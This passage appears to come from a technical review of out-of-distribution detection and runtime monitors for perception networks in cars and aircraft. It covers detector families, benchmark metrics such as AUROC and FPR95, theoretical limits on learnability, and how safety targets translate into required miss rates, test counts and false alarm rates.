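Density models can give unfamiliar images high likelihoods, in large part because simple images are easy to predict. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found the highest likelihoods for single-colour images and attributes most of the variation in likelihood to image complexity. Images of house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals. Fog also smooths an image, so a density model for a car might rate a foggy road as more likely than a clear one.

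Images can have such high density and still almost never appear in the training distribution, because density is probability per unit of volume, and the region they occupy can have almost no volume. For example, if 3,072 independent numbers are each drawn from a standard bell curve, the point with the highest density has every number equal to 0. Yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units from that point, because there is far more volume at that distance.

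*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) uses this idea to fix the detector. The fixed detector accepts an image only if both the density and the model's local intrinsic dimension are high. This dimension is the number of independent directions in which the image can change and still be one the model can generate. A small value indicates a region with negligible probability.

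### Disagreement between models, sensors and frames

Disagreement among several networks trained on the same task can also serve as an OOD score, although it misses any confident mistake that they all share. Developers usually measure it as

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy of the label probabilities. If one network is certain of "car" and another of "truck", the average prediction is half and half, and the disagreement is log 2, or 0.69. If both networks are torn equally between car and truck, the disagreement is 0, because each is already uncertain by itself.

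Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, which it runs repeatedly with different random units switched off, but the repeated runs still multiply the computation.

Comparing different kinds of measurement can give more independent evidence. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, or if a conventional image-processing algorithm puts the centreline somewhere clearly different. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but the designers did not trust it to enforce safety. Such a comparison only helps if the two sources fail separately. In fog, two cameras may both miss an obstacle that a radar might detect. When two sources disagree,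 the monitor also cannot immediately identify which is wrong.

Comparing successive video frames is an easy check, because the same object should appear in roughly the same place once the software has allowed for movement. Monitors can look for boxes that jump, objects that vanish and labels that switch, as happened before the Uber crash. But Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which disappear when the image changes slightly, from errors that arise where training data were scarce. Errors of the second kind tend to persist from frame to frame. If Uber's software had labelled Herzberg "other" in every frame, checking whether the labels agreed would not have revealed the error.

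### Training with examples of outliers

The scores described so far do not require any unfamiliar images, but developers can also collect some and train the network to treat them differently. Outlier Exposure, an early method of this kind, trains a classifier to spread its softmax values evenly over the labels when it receives an unfamiliar image.

Liu and colleagues do the equivalent with energy. They add a penalty to the usual training loss,

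max(0, E(familiar) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²,

where m_in and m_out are margins set by the developer. A familiar image incurs a penalty if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier incurs one if its energy is below m_out. Their outliers came from a large collection of web images, minus those also found in the familiar data sets.

This made detection much better in their tests, but it changes what the detector measures. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, at the optimum, this energy training is equivalent to training a two-way classifier to separate the familiar images from the chosen outliers. The training does not determine how that classifier classifies an input that resembles neither. A visibility monitor trained on labelled fog and glare has the same weakness.

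### Borrowing a foundation model

A network trained only to separate cars from trucks has little need to learn the features that distinguish a dog from either. Foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied image collections, may learn those features anyway. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes these models as a new approach to scores based on a network's outputs.

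Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in a common feature space, so that a picture lies close to its caption. A developer can compare an image with short texts naming the known labels, and flag it if none matches well. The match is measured by the cosine of the angle between the image vector and each text vector. Some methods then apply softmax to the cosines, which has the same flaw as in the worked example, because cosines of 0.30 and 0.20 give the same softmax values as 0.20 and 0.10. Developers can also add texts for things outside the label set, such as "a road in thick fog". They then need a list of texts instead of a collection of example outliers, but somebody still has to think of the right texts.

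Other methods use general-purpose image features without text. DINO, a model trained on images alone, can supply the features for a nearest-neighbour detector in place of the car's own network. The reference images must still come from the car's training data. Unfamiliarity to the foundation model would be the wrong measure, because the internet images it was trained on may include foggy roads even if the car's training data does not. Müller and Hein also note that the pretraining data may not be public, in which case outsiders cannot check what the model was trained on.

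Using a foundation model adds a second large network to the system. Li and colleagues found overlap in the features of a very large model, which suggests that size alone will not solve the problem.

### Finding objects and labelling pixels

Most of these methods were first developed for classifiers that give one label to a whole image. A car must also locate each object. An object-finding network outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence value. A detector can score every box by its softmax values, energy or features, but it cannot score a pedestrian the network missed, because that pedestrian has no box.

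In the heavy-noise test by Dario and colleagues, the runway network was wrong on 82% of the images under the heaviest noise. The monitor based on image properties flagged all of them, while the box monitor flagged only about 13%. A likely reason is that the box monitor examines features of detections, so it has little to examine when the network finds no runway.

Scoring the whole image avoids this but can overlook small objects. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image. Such an image may look ordinary by any whole-image measure.

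Semantic segmentation networks assign a label to every pixel, so every part of the image can have its own score. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies the nearest-neighbour idea to these networks. It compares the features at each location with a library of features from the training images and averages the distances to the k closest. The resulting map can show an unfamiliar object on the road even if the network labelled it as road surface. Developers still have to decide how large or how near an unfamiliar patch must be before the system flags it. The amount of computation grows with the number of locations multiplied by the size of the library.

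### Predicting missed objects directly

Some monitors are trained to predict when the network will miss something, rather than to measure how unfamiliar the input is. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one that checks a lidar-based 3D object detector for patterns of internal activity that accompany missed objects. Activity in earlier layers was more useful than in the final layer, perhaps because later layers have discarded information about the object.

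Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor to detect when an object-detection network misses people. They ran the network, YOLOv8, on photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around every person. A person counted as found if the network drew a sufficiently confident box and the area it shared with the annotators' box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. They labelled an image "unsafe" if the network missed anyone and "safe" otherwise.

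The monitor takes YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and combines them with a summary of the same image from DINO. It converts the combined features into one vector of 64 numbers and the DINO summary into another. The score is the cosine of the angle between them. During training, the monitor learns to make the vectors point in the same direction for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stay fixed. In use, it flags an image if the cosine falls below 0.843.

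That design gives a reason to expect flags on strange inputs. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are usually almost at right angles. Their cosine is near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, so a cosine above 0.843 is extremely unlikely by chance. The argument is weaker because strange inputs don't necessarily produce random vectors. A network can give a strange input the features of something familiar, as it did with the traffic cone.

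YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. The gain was smaller in rain, snow and fog, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unusual image, including sketches and cartoons, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper concludes that the method also reaches 85% on new kinds of image, but its own results contradict this. The monitor improves the figures by rejecting images in which YOLOv8 probably missed someone, rather than by finding the missed people.

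Most of the benefit seems to come from training on labelled misses with both sets of features. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the cosine with an ordinary small network, the result fell by less than one percentage point. The choice of foundation model also mattered little. DINO did slightly better than CLIP despite having about a fifth as many parameters. The researchers suggest that CLIP's training on captions makes it less sensitive to details such as partly hidden bodies.

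One missed face in a crowd gets the same safe or unsafe label as a lone pedestrian missed in front of the car, and the monitor does not show where the missed person is. It was also trained on one network's mistakes, so developers would probably have to retrain it after a major update to that network. Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 adds significant computing time, which the paper does not measure.

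### The methods compared

The computing costs below are those of using the detector, except where the table mentions training.

| Family | Data needed | Computing cost | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image properties and operating parameters | Familiar images, or limits from the ODD | Very low | New objects in an otherwise ordinary scene |
| Softmax and energy | Familiar images to set the threshold | Very low | New objects that resemble a known label |
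| Feature distance | Features of training images, plus labels for Mahalanobis | Low, but nearest neighbour needs more memory | Differences the network has not learned to represent |
| Reconstruction and density | Familiar images without labels | A second model, often slow for diffusion | Simple images, or anomalies the model rebuilds well |
| Disagreement | Training data for several models, another sensor, or video | High for several models, low for video checks | Mistakes shared by all models, sensors or frames |
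| Example outliers | Familiar images and a collection of outliers | Extra training, then very low | Outliers unlike those in the collection |
| Foundation models | A pretrained model, with label names or familiar images | A second large network | Inputs familiar to the large model but new to the smaller one |
| Missed-object prediction | Images with every relevant object marked, and the network's errors on them | Varies, and high if it uses a foundation model | Causes of misses that were absent from training |

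### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar images. They choose a false alarm rate, score the images, and sort the scores from most to least familiar. With 10,000 images and a chosen rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies this rule to nearest-neighbour distances. The 5% figure is a research convention and does not make a system safe.

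This procedure needs no unfamiliar images, which Sun and colleagues count as an advantage because nobody can collect every kind. But without them, it can't measure the miss rate. Developers can estimate that rate on a set of outliers, but the estimate applies only to outliers of that kind. In missed-object prediction, a false alarm is a flag on an image in which the perception system missed nothing, whether or not the image is familiar. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, set their threshold to flag 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everybody.

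The threshold should be set using images that the network was not trained on, because a network often fits its training images unusually closely. These images also should not be nearly identical to the training images. Dario and colleagues kept all images of the same runway together when they divided their data into training and validation sets, because a random split would have put nearly identical pictures in both sets.

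Even a carefully chosen rate may not hold in use. Dario and colleagues describe a check on image properties that could, for example, treat the most extreme 1% of values as abnormal. Applied to both ends of four properties, that threshold would flag at most 8% of the training images. Their results imply that, on test images of 79 other runways, the check flagged about 18% of the images that had already passed the check on position and attitude. Those images had no added fog or noise. The training set covered only 22 runways, and a different runway was apparently enough to make many ordinary images look unfamiliar.

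## How well do detectors find the inputs that cause failures?

Current detectors flag most inputs that look nothing like the training data, but they miss many, sometimes most, of those that differ only in detail. They are even worse at identifying inputs the model will get wrong. Published figures are also easy to misinterpret, because papers use the same abbreviation for different measures.

### AUROC and FPR95

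Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar images, and a higher score means less familiar. The familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. The unfamiliar ones score 2.5, 15.5, 18.5, 22 and 25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is how often an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one, across all pairs of the two. There are 100 pairs here. The unfamiliar image at 2.5 outscores two familiar images, the next two outscore 15 and 18 of them, and the last two outscore all 20. That makes 75 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

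FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and its meaning depends on which images count as positive. If familiar images are positive, the detector must accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts, which is the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. In the example, the threshold falls between 19 and 20 and the detector misses three of the five unfamiliar images, so FPR95 is 60%. If unfamiliar images are positive, the detector must flag 95% of them, which here means all five. The threshold must then be just below 2.5, where the detector also flags 18 of the 20 familiar images, so FPR95 is 90%.

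Papers differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar images count as positive, even when they use the same images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that many later papers rely on, counts unfamiliar images as positive. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses OpenOOD's images but counts familiar ones as positive. The choice does not change AUROC.

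### Near and far cases in photographs

Researchers call unfamiliar images "far" if they look very different from the training data and "near" if the differences are subtle. For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, OpenOOD's far images include handwritten digits, and its near images include photographs of other everyday objects. OpenOOD's largest test uses a classifier with 1,000 labels, trained on ImageNet photographs. With so many labels it was hard to say which content was near, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the image sets by how well detectors did on them, which means that "near" in that test partly means "difficult".

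The 2016 baseline, which scores each input by its top softmax value, reached an AUROC of 76% on the near sets and 85% on the far ones. ASH, which simplifies the network's internal activity before computing a score, was the best of the detectors that need no retraining, with 78% on the near sets and 96% on the far ones. Years of work had therefore improved detection mostly on the far sets.

Newer networks have not closed the gap. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 21 detectors with a recent classifier trained on much more than the 1,000-label collection. For each set, the table gives the highest AUROC among the 21 detectors and the lowest miss rate when 5% of familiar images are flagged.

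| Unfamiliar images | Lowest miss rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Hand-checked photographs of other objects (NINCO) | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| The hardest earlier set (IN1k-OOD) | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The images in the last row come from ImageNet. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 images without any of the 1,000 labels, and the annotators confirmed that 655 of these showed something outside the 1,000 classes. They could not decide about another 980, so people also find it unclear which images fall outside the classes.

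The last two rows have almost the same AUROC, but their miss rates differ by 17 points. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that no car or aircraft could use because they would flag half of all familiar images. The miss rates are optimistic because each row reports its best detector, which differs from row to row and can't be chosen without knowing what will turn up. Some of the older test sets inflate the miss rates instead, because they contain a few images of familiar things and count it as a miss when a detector correctly accepts one.

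Detectors based on vision-language models also score lower on near sets than on far ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 80% and 84% on OpenOOD's two near sets and 97% on a far set of textures. The AUROC was 100% when the classifier was for everyday objects and the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, but that result is of little use to a safety engineer.

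### Why rankings change from one set to another

Zhang and colleagues found no detector that scored best in every test. On the near images for the ten-label classifier, nearest-neighbour distance scored 91% and ASH 75%. On the near images for the 1,000-label classifier, ASH scored 78% and nearest-neighbour distance 71%. The order can change even between two near sets for the same classifier. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), softmax scores 69% and nearest-neighbour distance 66% on one near set, but softmax scores 78% and nearest-neighbour distance 82% on the other.

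Each set of unfamiliar images differs from the training data in its own way, and a detector does well if it happens to be sensitive to those differences. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with the Mahalanobis detector by reducing a network's features to the 32 directions that captured most of the variation in familiar images and one unfamiliar set combined. Detection improved for that set but got worse for others. Choosing the best number of directions separately for each set raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but this requires having the unfamiliar images in advance.

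This also undermines a common test of detectors tuned on examples of outliers, in which developers tune on half of an unfamiliar data set and test on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this with a harder test, tuning on several sets and testing on one they had left out. For a linear rule applied to all of a network's features, the AUROC on the 1,000-label task fell from 98.9% in the common test to 91.7% in the harder one. On a 100-label task it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, while a score with no tuning reached 80.8%. On this task, tuning had made the detector worse at finding anything new, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular data sets.

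Tuning a single number on a separate validation set did not cause this harm, and the loss shrank as Lee and Kang added more sets to the tuning data. The equivalent of the harder test for a car's visibility monitor would be to leave out a whole condition, such as dust, during development and then check whether the monitor flags it.

### Roads and medical images

A 2026 benchmark tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images altered with three kinds of weather and four kinds of adversarial attack (changes computed to mislead a network). Detectors based on distances between features were the most consistent, closely followed by density models. Detectors that reconstruct the image varied much more. These results are useful for altered versions of ordinary road scenes, but detecting an unexpected object, such as a mattress on the road, is a different problem.

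To find such an obstacle, a detector has to score every pixel, and error rates per pixel are easy to misread. In an image of two million pixels, a false alarm rate of 5% can mean 100,000 flagged pixels in every frame. A detector can also have a low miss rate per pixel and still miss most obstacles. If one nearby obstacle covers 20,000 pixels and ten distant ones cover 100 each, a detector that flags only the nearby one finds 95% of the unfamiliar pixels but misses ten of the eleven obstacles. Developers therefore also need to count whole objects, separately by distance.

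Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 14 medical imaging data sets covering tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Their main finding was that conclusions from benchmarks of ordinary photographs did not hold for medical images. A hospital therefore has little reason to trust a detector based on good OpenOOD results, and would need results on its own type of scan.

### Errors caught during landing

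Dario and colleagues counted how many of the runway network's errors each monitor caught and how many correct outputs it rejected. The results below are for the ordinary test images, on which the network was wrong about 20% of the time.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties (the OOD detector) | 20% | 19% |
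| Box monitor on the network's features | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected 10% of images at random would catch about 10% of the errors. The position check and the OOD detector did hardly better than random rejection on these images, while the box monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Together, the three caught about half the errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. The error rate among the images they accepted was still about 18%.

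Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gains would nearly add up even if each monitor flagged errors at random, independently of the others. Together they would then have caught about 51% of the errors.

The OOD detector flagged deliberately degraded images much more often, but it still missed many of them. It flagged every image with medium or heavy defocus blur. With a medium blur like that of frosted glass, the network misread 39% of the images, but the detector flagged only 19% of the images and caught about 16% of the errors. Someone who tested only defocus blur would have concluded that the detector handles blur perfectly.

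### Unfamiliar inputs and model errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety engineer wants a detector to catch the model's errors, and that the usual measure, success at spotting unfamiliar inputs, is a poor substitute. They tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset, and compared every pair of monitors both on finding unfamiliar inputs and on finding errors. The two comparisons did not agree. For example, a box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar inputs.

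The person-detection results of Zimmermann and colleagues support the objection. They adapted three OOD detectors to predict whether the object-detection network had missed anyone in an image. On ordinary photographs these reached AUROCs of 52% to 54%, little better than guessing. The monitor trained on labelled misses reached 93%. It had the advantage of learning from the network's mistakes, while the OOD detectors had learned only from images without any. But labels alone do not explain the difference. A simpler monitor with the same labels, using only DINO's features, raised the share of people found in accepted images by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the full design. (An image of a crowd has more people to miss, so part of the 93% may come from recognising crowds.)

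The gap was smaller on sketches, cartoons and other unusual images, where the trained monitor's average AUROC fell to 80% and that of nearest-neighbour distance rose to 69%. On sketches and handmade objects, an OOD detector was slightly better than the trained monitor at selecting images in which the network had found the people.

Flagging an unfamiliar input can also be justified when the model's output is correct. If developers have no evidence about a system's accuracy in dense fog, they can't rely on its output there, even when it happens to be right. Dario and colleagues defend their OOD detector on these precautionary grounds. In the heaviest fog, it caught 96% of the runway network's errors, compared with 27% for the box monitor. However, it did so by flagging nearly every image, and it had almost no ability to distinguish the images that would cause errors from the rest.

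The objection is therefore right about how to grade a monitor, but it does not make OOD detectors useless. Guérin and colleagues want to keep unfamiliar inputs in the tests and score monitors on how well they detect errors. They also improved a box monitor slightly by leaving misread training images out when fitting it. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its flags that were correct barely changed.

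### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues go further and argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing. Scores based on a classifier's output measure uncertainty about the label, and distances between features measure whether the network's internal response is unusual. Neither measures whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, which makes the classifier uncertain even though the images are familiar. Output-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. In another test, with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 54%.

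They make the same argument about density models with a one-dimensional example. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags larger numbers and reaches 92%. It does better because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be larger on average, which cannot be learned from the familiar data alone.

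Common remedies did not remove the problem in their tests. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else", assigned bottles and cans to "something else" but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Training another network with Outlier Exposure lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance, so the remedy could make a car worse at reading the rainy road it should handle.

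An imperfect measure can still be useful, and the 1.2% miss rate on plants shows that unusual features and a different source often go together. The argument is strongest for near cases, but even there Rozumnyi and colleagues partly answer it with vision-language models. The best model missed 51% of the mislabelled ImageNet photographs when it used automatically generated names of things outside the 1,000 labels, and 6% when the researchers gave it the correct names of everything in those photographs.

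That model's features evidently contain most of the information needed to tell these images apart. This counts against the idea that near cases are hopeless, though Li and colleagues mainly criticized networks trained only on familiar data and accept that broad pretraining helps. The result also supports their point that a detector needs information about which differences matter.

### What no detector can guarantee

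Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether more training data could eventually solve the problem. In their setting, a learning procedure receives only labelled familiar examples and must produce a rule that labels familiar inputs and flags the rest. They call the task learnable if a single procedure, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it for any familiar and unfamiliar distributions within an agreed range.

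If that range includes every possible pair of distributions, the task is not learnable, except in trivial cases, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose that 10% of familiar images show light haze, and that half of all images in use are unfamiliar. In one scenario, the unfamiliar images never show haze and look nothing like the familiar ones, so the best rule accepts hazy images and makes no errors. In another, all the unfamiliar images look exactly like the hazy familiar ones. The best rule then flags haze and is wrong on 5% of images, while a rule that accepts haze is wrong on 50%. The training data are identical in both scenarios, so no procedure can determine which rule is better, however many examples it uses.

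Ruling out overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for familiar and unfamiliar inputs that never overlap, provided that the available rules have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many different inputs. Roughly, such rules have to accept inputs that fall between the training examples, and some of those inputs may be unfamiliar.

The theorems leave several possibilities open. If there are finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the set of rules is rich enough, a procedure can in principle collect every familiar input and flag everything else. This is impractical for digital images, which are finite in number but far too numerous. Narrowing the range of distributions is more useful. Fang and colleagues show that, with a limited number of familiar distributions, the task is learnable exactly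 when a single rule can come close to the best result on familiar inputs and on all the unfamiliar ones in the range at the same time.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, based on familiar data alone, that a detector will flag every unfamiliar input. They do not give the miss rate of any particular detector in fog. A claim about detecting specified kinds of fog, glare and sensor fault can still be true and testable. Adding a sensor, such as a radar, can also help by removing an overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

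### What test images leave out

Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from other datasets, because these are easy to obtain and clearly labelled. Hodge and colleagues describe messier causes of unfamiliar inputs in real systems, including a worn mounting that lets the camera vibrate and a software module that expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit. A temperature in the wrong unit doesn't appear in the image, so an image benchmark can't test whether a monitor would catch it.

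Real changes may also be gradual. A lens can get dirtier over weeks, and fog can thicken along a road, but a benchmark usually contains two separate sets of images. Dario and colleagues came closer to real use by testing three strengths of each degradation. However, they added the degradations to synthetic images and left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged, whereas a real fault might affect several instruments together.

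Benchmarks may even penalise warnings that a safety engineer wants. In one of OpenOOD's tests, blurred or otherwise altered photographs of known objects count as familiar, because a good classifier should still recognise them. Zhang and colleagues found this test hard for every detector. Flagging a blurred photograph counts as a false alarm even if the classifier misreads it, although a pilot would need that warning if a landing system misread a blurred runway.

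## How reliable must a detector be, and how can that be shown?

A miss rate of 1% may be low enough for a car that meets an unfamiliar input once a year, but far too high for one that meets them every hour. Engineers therefore start from the amount of harm the whole system is allowed to cause, usually given as a rate per hour of operation, and work back to how reliable the detector must be.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

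An unfamiliar input leads to harm when the car meets one, the model fails dangerously on it, the detector misses it, and nothing else, such as an attentive driver or a second sensor, prevents the harm. If we assume for now that a flag always brings the car to safety, then

harm rate = encounter rate × chance of dangerous failure × miss rate × chance of harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets an unfamiliar input once in 100 hours (0.01 per hour), that the model fails dangerously on 1 in 10 of these inputs, and that 1 in 10 undetected failures causes harm. Without a detector, the harm rate would be 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per hour. To reach a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the detector has to cut this by a factor of 1,000, so its miss rate can be at most 10⁻³. At the target rate, a million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would still cause harm about once every ten days.

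Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of its safety, and note that a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards. In this example, a 1% miss rate would give a harm rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target. The detectors in the previous section missed 1.2% of unfamiliar images on their easiest set, and far more on the others.

Developers can also work on the other factors. If they add a second sensor that independently catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, the permitted miss rate rises from 10⁻³ to 10⁻². If they narrow the ODD and the car stays inside it, the encounter rate falls. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe simulations in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. They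 suggest using the system's hazard analysis to find these situations and building monitors specifically for them.

The formula covers only unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs that the model gets wrong can also cause harm, so part of the same target must be set aside for those errors.

### Which misses count

The miss rate in the formula covers only unfamiliar inputs on which the model fails dangerously, and it can be very different from the miss rate over all unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, the model fails dangerously on 100 of them, and the detector misses 10 of the 1,000. The overall miss rate is 1%, but the miss rate in the formula is 10% if all 10 misses are among the dangerous failures and zero if none are.

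A detector's misses may cluster on the inputs that the perception network gets wrong, because the features that lead the network to report a traffic cone as a helicopter can also make the cone look normal to the detector. The opposite can also happen. Heavy fog, for example, causes the network to fail but also triggers almost any check on image contrast. Only testing can show which effect dominates for a given model and detector.

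Ferreira and colleagues point out that developers can run such a test without new images, using only labels that record whether the model's output for each image was correct. For a safety requirement, developers must also separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. For example, missing a pedestrian may be fatal, but mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the car drives.

### How many tests are enough

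If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent encounters is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 10⁻³, this chance falls below 5% at 2,995 encounters. About 3,000 unfamiliar encounters without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 10⁻³. If there is one miss, showing the same takes about 4,700 encounters. By the argument above, these should all be encounters in which the model fails dangerously.

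A detector that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test, which allows no misses in 3,000 encounters. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has about a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 74% chance.

If a vehicle encounters 0.01 unfamiliar inputs per hour, ordinary driving yields 3,000 of them in 300,000 hours and 3,000 dangerous failures in 3 million hours. Demonstrating the harm target directly would take about 30 million hours of driving without harm. Testing the factors separately takes less driving, mainly because developers can stage encounters on a test track or in a simulator rather than wait for them.

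Staged encounters are rarely independent, though. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames are only 100 seconds of video, perhaps of a single bank of fog. Ten versions of each of 300 foggy scenes may provide little more evidence than 300 independent encounters, and 300 encounters without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. The mix of hazards also matters, because a detector can meet the 10⁻³ limit overall while missing every instance of a hazard that makes up fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

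Hodge and colleagues doubt that statistical testing can cover this long tail of rare situations. They also say it is hard to estimate how often a system will leave its designed conditions and how it will perform there. The formula multiplies those estimates by the miss rate, so a proportional error in any of them changes the result as much as the same error in the miss rate. If the three other factors in the example were each twice as large as assumed, their product would be eight times as large. The permitted miss rate would fall to 1 in 8,000, and the test would need about 24,000 encounters.

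### False alarms by the hour

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. The usual research threshold flags 5% of familiar inputs, so a detector using it would flag 5,400 frames in an hour of ordinary driving.

Most flags would also be wrong on a drive that did include unfamiliar inputs, because such inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Among a million inputs, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only about 1 in 54 of these 50,900 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%.

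Hodge and colleagues conclude that a low miss rate matters more in a safety-critical system than a high AUROC, but that too many false alarms slow the system down and make its operators distrust it. A false alarm can also be dangerous if the car brakes in response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one unnecessary braking in a million injures somebody. A limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour would allow one unnecessary braking every ten hours. The false alarm rate therefore needs its own safety requirement, and the threshold has to meet both that requirement and the one for misses.

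### Why frames are the wrong unit

Developers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent across frames, a 5% false alarm rate per frame would produce three in a row about 13.5 times in an hour of 108,000 frames (0.05³ × 108,000), and five in a row about once in 30 hours.

But frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. If the 5,400 flagged frames came in 54 episodes of 100 frames each, every episode would last over three seconds and the five-frame rule would remove none of them. The driver would get about one interruption a minute. That is far better than 5,400 interruptions, but the improvement comes entirely from the correlation between frames.

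Correlation affects misses in the same way. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random will flag nearly every encounter that lasts a second. If it instead misses every frame of 5% of encounters, its miss rate per frame is the same, but filtering cannot recover the missed encounters. The requirement should therefore apply to whole encounters, and a flag should count only if it comes early enough to be useful. Filtering also delays the flag. Five frames take only a sixth of a second, but a vehicle at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres during a one-second filter.

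Cima and colleagues raise the same problem for the software that combines an aircraft detector's outputs over time. Common filtering methods assume that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, but that assumption fails wherever the detector is persistently weak. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring average error separately for different parts of the operating conditions, because a low overall average can hide a region with high error.

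### Guaranteeing the false alarm rate

Developers usually measure the false alarm rate on a finite set of familiar images, so the true rate may be higher. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can bound it for any detector. Developers set aside n familiar images that they did not use for training, called the calibration set, and score them. If higher scores mean less familiar, the conformal p-value of a new image x is

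p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If 19 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p = (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. If the detector flags every image with p ≤ 0.05, its false alarm rate is at most 5% on average.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new familiar image is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. This holds however the detector computes its score. *iDECODe* (2022) obtains the same bound for a detector that applies random transformations to each image before scoring it.

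Exchangeability holds if all the images are drawn independently from one distribution. It fails when a car moves to a new country or a hospital replaces its scanner. A change of airport raised the runway monitor's false alarm rate well above the intended level. Small false alarm rates also require large calibration sets, because p cannot be below 1/(n + 1) with n calibration images. Flagging at most one familiar frame per hour, or 1 in 108,000, requires at least 107,999 calibration images.

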